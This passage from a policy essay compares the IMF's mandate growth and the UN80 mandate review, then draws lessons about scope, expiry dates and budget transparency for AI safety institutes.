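The IMF's funding didn't grow enough to match its new work. According to the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Key Findings*, the Fund managed by finding savings, changing priorities and putting staff under heavy pressure, and its coverage of both old and new subjects became uneven. It was supposed to take up a subject only if it was "macrocritical", meaning important to economic stability, but the evaluators thought this and the Fund's other criteria were too easy to meet. The Fund had never decided that any of the newer subjects no longer qualified, and it was already taking up AI.

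One cause was that the managing director published an agenda for the Fund so often that managers had a reason to keep adding subjects to avoid repeating themselves.

All five strategies began with the managing director, and most board members thought that she and a few powerful states had largely decided how far to take them. This resembles Liu's account of ambitious managers and powerful principals, though the evidence of influence is only what board members perceived. The evaluators also couldn't measure displacement, because the Fund's time-recording system didn't systematically track which subjects staff worked on.

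The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Recommendations* called for a strategy for choosing among subjects, with decisions about scope tied to money and risk. It also recommended clearer guidance to staff, a statement of principles for working with other organisations, and budget records that show spending by subject. It warned that such records might require a new computer system and more form-filling by staff.

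The IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, supported better budget records but resisted a separate strategy. In her *Statement by the Managing Director* (2024), she recalled that a similar exercise between 2004 and 2006 had cost a great deal and was widely thought to have produced little. Most board members saw merit in a strategy, according to *The Chair's Summing Up* (2024), but Georgieva proposed as a compromise that the next surveillance review set priorities among the newer subjects.

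That was an odd tool to choose. Management's own plan, the IMF's *Implementation Plan in Response to the Board-Endorsed Recommendations from the IEO Evaluation* (2025), admits that earlier surveillance reviews had set priorities without linking them to resources, which helped the Fund's work grow beyond what it could support. The new review was supposed to link the two, but only in general terms, with detailed costs to follow.

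By October 2025 the Fund had completed two of the six actions it had planned, and one was overdue. The completed actions were an update to its staff guidance and, according to the IMF's *Fifteenth Periodic Monitoring Report on the Status of Management Implementation Plans* (2025), three discussions with the board about budget information. The reform was meant to restrain countable work, but it too had become a list of countable steps, and the auditors who track those steps don't assess whether they solve the problem.

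The surveillance review was due to finish in May 2026 but was still under way that summer. The Bretton Woods Committee's *Read Our New Backgrounder on IMF Surveillance and the Upcoming Review* (2026) gave the Fund's October meetings as the new deadline. By then the argument had become more political. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had called for the Fund to return to its core mandate. The Bretton Woods Project, a group that monitors the Fund, replied in *The IMF's upcoming surveillance review* (2025) that the core work affects human rights and the climate, so the Fund couldn't sensibly leave those subjects out.

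The board was also divided when it discussed the Fund's climate work in 2026. A few members questioned whether that work had crowded out the core mandate, but most wanted support for it to continue, according to Bretton Woods Project's *New Independent Evaluation Office report calls for stronger integration of climate* (2026). Time records from the years when the climate work began might have shown whether it displaced core work.

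AI institutes could avoid this dispute by publishing how much staff and computing time each subject receives. These figures should serve only as a record, because if ministers set a target for hours spent on alignment, managers could meet it by relabelling other work.

### Expiry dates and the UN's 4,000 mandates

An expiry date means that supporters have to argue for continuing a task, rather than critics for ending it. The UN has been considering expiry dates as part of UN80, a reform programme it launched in March 2025. The UN Secretary-General's *Mandate implementation review* (2025) found that the UN Secretariat's budgets cite nearly 4,000 resolutions and other documents as grounds for its work, and that more than 85 percent of them contain no instructions on when to review or end a task. About 50 of the citations refer to mandates that appear inactive, such as the Millennium Development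 Goals, which had a deadline of 2015.

Governments order some work that is easy to count but little used. The Secretariat published more than 1,100 reports in 2024, and almost two-thirds of them had fewer than 2,000 downloads. Meetings and reports cost over $360 million that year, not counting staff time spent on research and drafting. Downloads are a crude measure, since a report that only 20 diplomats read may matter greatly to them.

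An earlier review, begun in 2006, failed after governments tried to examine mandates one by one. This time the Secretary-General proposed general rules, including expiry clauses in new resolutions. Governments, who are the secretariat's principals, accepted a weaker version. In the UN General Assembly's *Mandate creation, implementation and review for an efficient and effective United Nations* (2026), they agreed to put review clauses in all new and renewed mandates and encouraged reviews every three to five years, but they promised clauses for ending mandates only "as appropriate".

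The resolution also exempts mandates that create institutions or set universal norms, unless governments decide otherwise. The first exemption probably covers the UN's scientific panel on AI, and the second may cover UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics. UNESCO and the ITU have their own governing bodies, which the General Assembly can only ask to conduct similar reviews.

The reform has broad support. *UN80 Member States agree on modalities for review of UN mandates*, by the human rights group ISHR, reports a vote of 168 to 4, with Russia the main opponent. ISHR warns against reviewing human rights mandates collectively, because some require quick responses to victims and others deal with problems that last for decades. By the end of May 2026, the working group in charge had produced templates and model clauses, according to Norway's *Progress Report by the Co-Chairs of the Ad Hoc Working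 Group* (2026). The working group has until April 2027 to finish, so it is too early to know whether the reform will end many mandates.

Mandate review may address the wrong problem. The blogger casquebleu, in *Thoughts on the UN80 mandate review*, argues that mandates don't cause the UN's duplication and inefficiency. The Secretary-General's own figures partly support this. About 80 percent of the UN system's money is voluntary, and donors earmark more than 85 percent of that. According to the report, agencies are likely to become more opportunistic as money gets scarcer. Reviewing UNESCO's mandate would do little to change what its AI donors want to fund.

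Expiry dates could also harm slow research. A ten-year alignment programme might face three reviews before it finished, and its staff would have good reason to produce something impressive before each one. The UN resolution says reviews should look at outcomes rather than activities, which works for a training programme but is awkward for research that may not have an outcome for years. Reviewers would have to ask whether the research had ruled out any ideas or found better questions. Only specialists could answer that, so research programmes with expiry dates need good outside review.

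### Dividing the work

When several organisations want to lead on an issue, each has a reason to produce its own principles, database and toolkit. An agreed division of labour would weaken that incentive. The UN resolution allows governments to review related mandates together, and AI readiness would be a good place to start because three UN agencies each assess it in their own way. Any savings wouldn't automatically go to hard problems, because none of the three has a laboratory and their donors might fund something else. Governments would also lose the second opinion that overlapping bodies can provide.

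General agreements of this kind tend to be vague. Georgieva doubted that a statement of principles for working with partners would be of much practical use to the IMF, because its partnerships vary so widely. That statement was the action overdue in October 2025. The evaluators suggested, more practically, that the Fund could point out that a subject is important and leave detailed work to an organisation with more expertise. Similarly, when its AI indicators raise a question about whether a test is valid, the OECD could pass that question to an AI safety institute.

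### The case for broad mandates

In AI, a narrow mandate can be out of date within a year. If Parliament had limited the UK institute in 2023 to the dangers of chatbots, its staff might have needed a new law before they could study agents that break into computer networks. *International AI Institutions* leaves open how an international AI body should update its mandate as the technology changes. Georgieva made a similar case for flexibility at the IMF, crediting it for the Fund's response to the financial crisis and the pandemic, and the evaluators agreed that a wider scope had helped the Fund adapt. A duty to find out whether safety tests and techniques work would probably stay relevant longer than a list of threats.

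Visible work, such as tests and reports, may also bring in money for research that politicians would never fund on its own. The UK institute's alignment grants, including partners' money, are small compared with its budget, but spread over three years they would come to about as much per year as Congress gives the US centre for all its work. A small share of a popular institute's budget can therefore buy more research than a large share of an obscure one's. But nobody knows whether tests and reports won the UK institute its money, and the argument fails if ministers spend each increase on more tests.

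Finally, a public institute may not be the best place to work on every hard problem. Universities can give a mathematician ten years to work on a theorem, charities can back an idea that would embarrass a minister if it failed, and companies have the models, the computers and the usage records. If these organisations are already doing the work well, an institute can reasonably leave it to them. But they don't cover everything. A company can study its own models more closely than any government can, yet it has little reason to publish how badly its test scores predicted its customers' complaints, and it can't make its rivals publish the same comparison.
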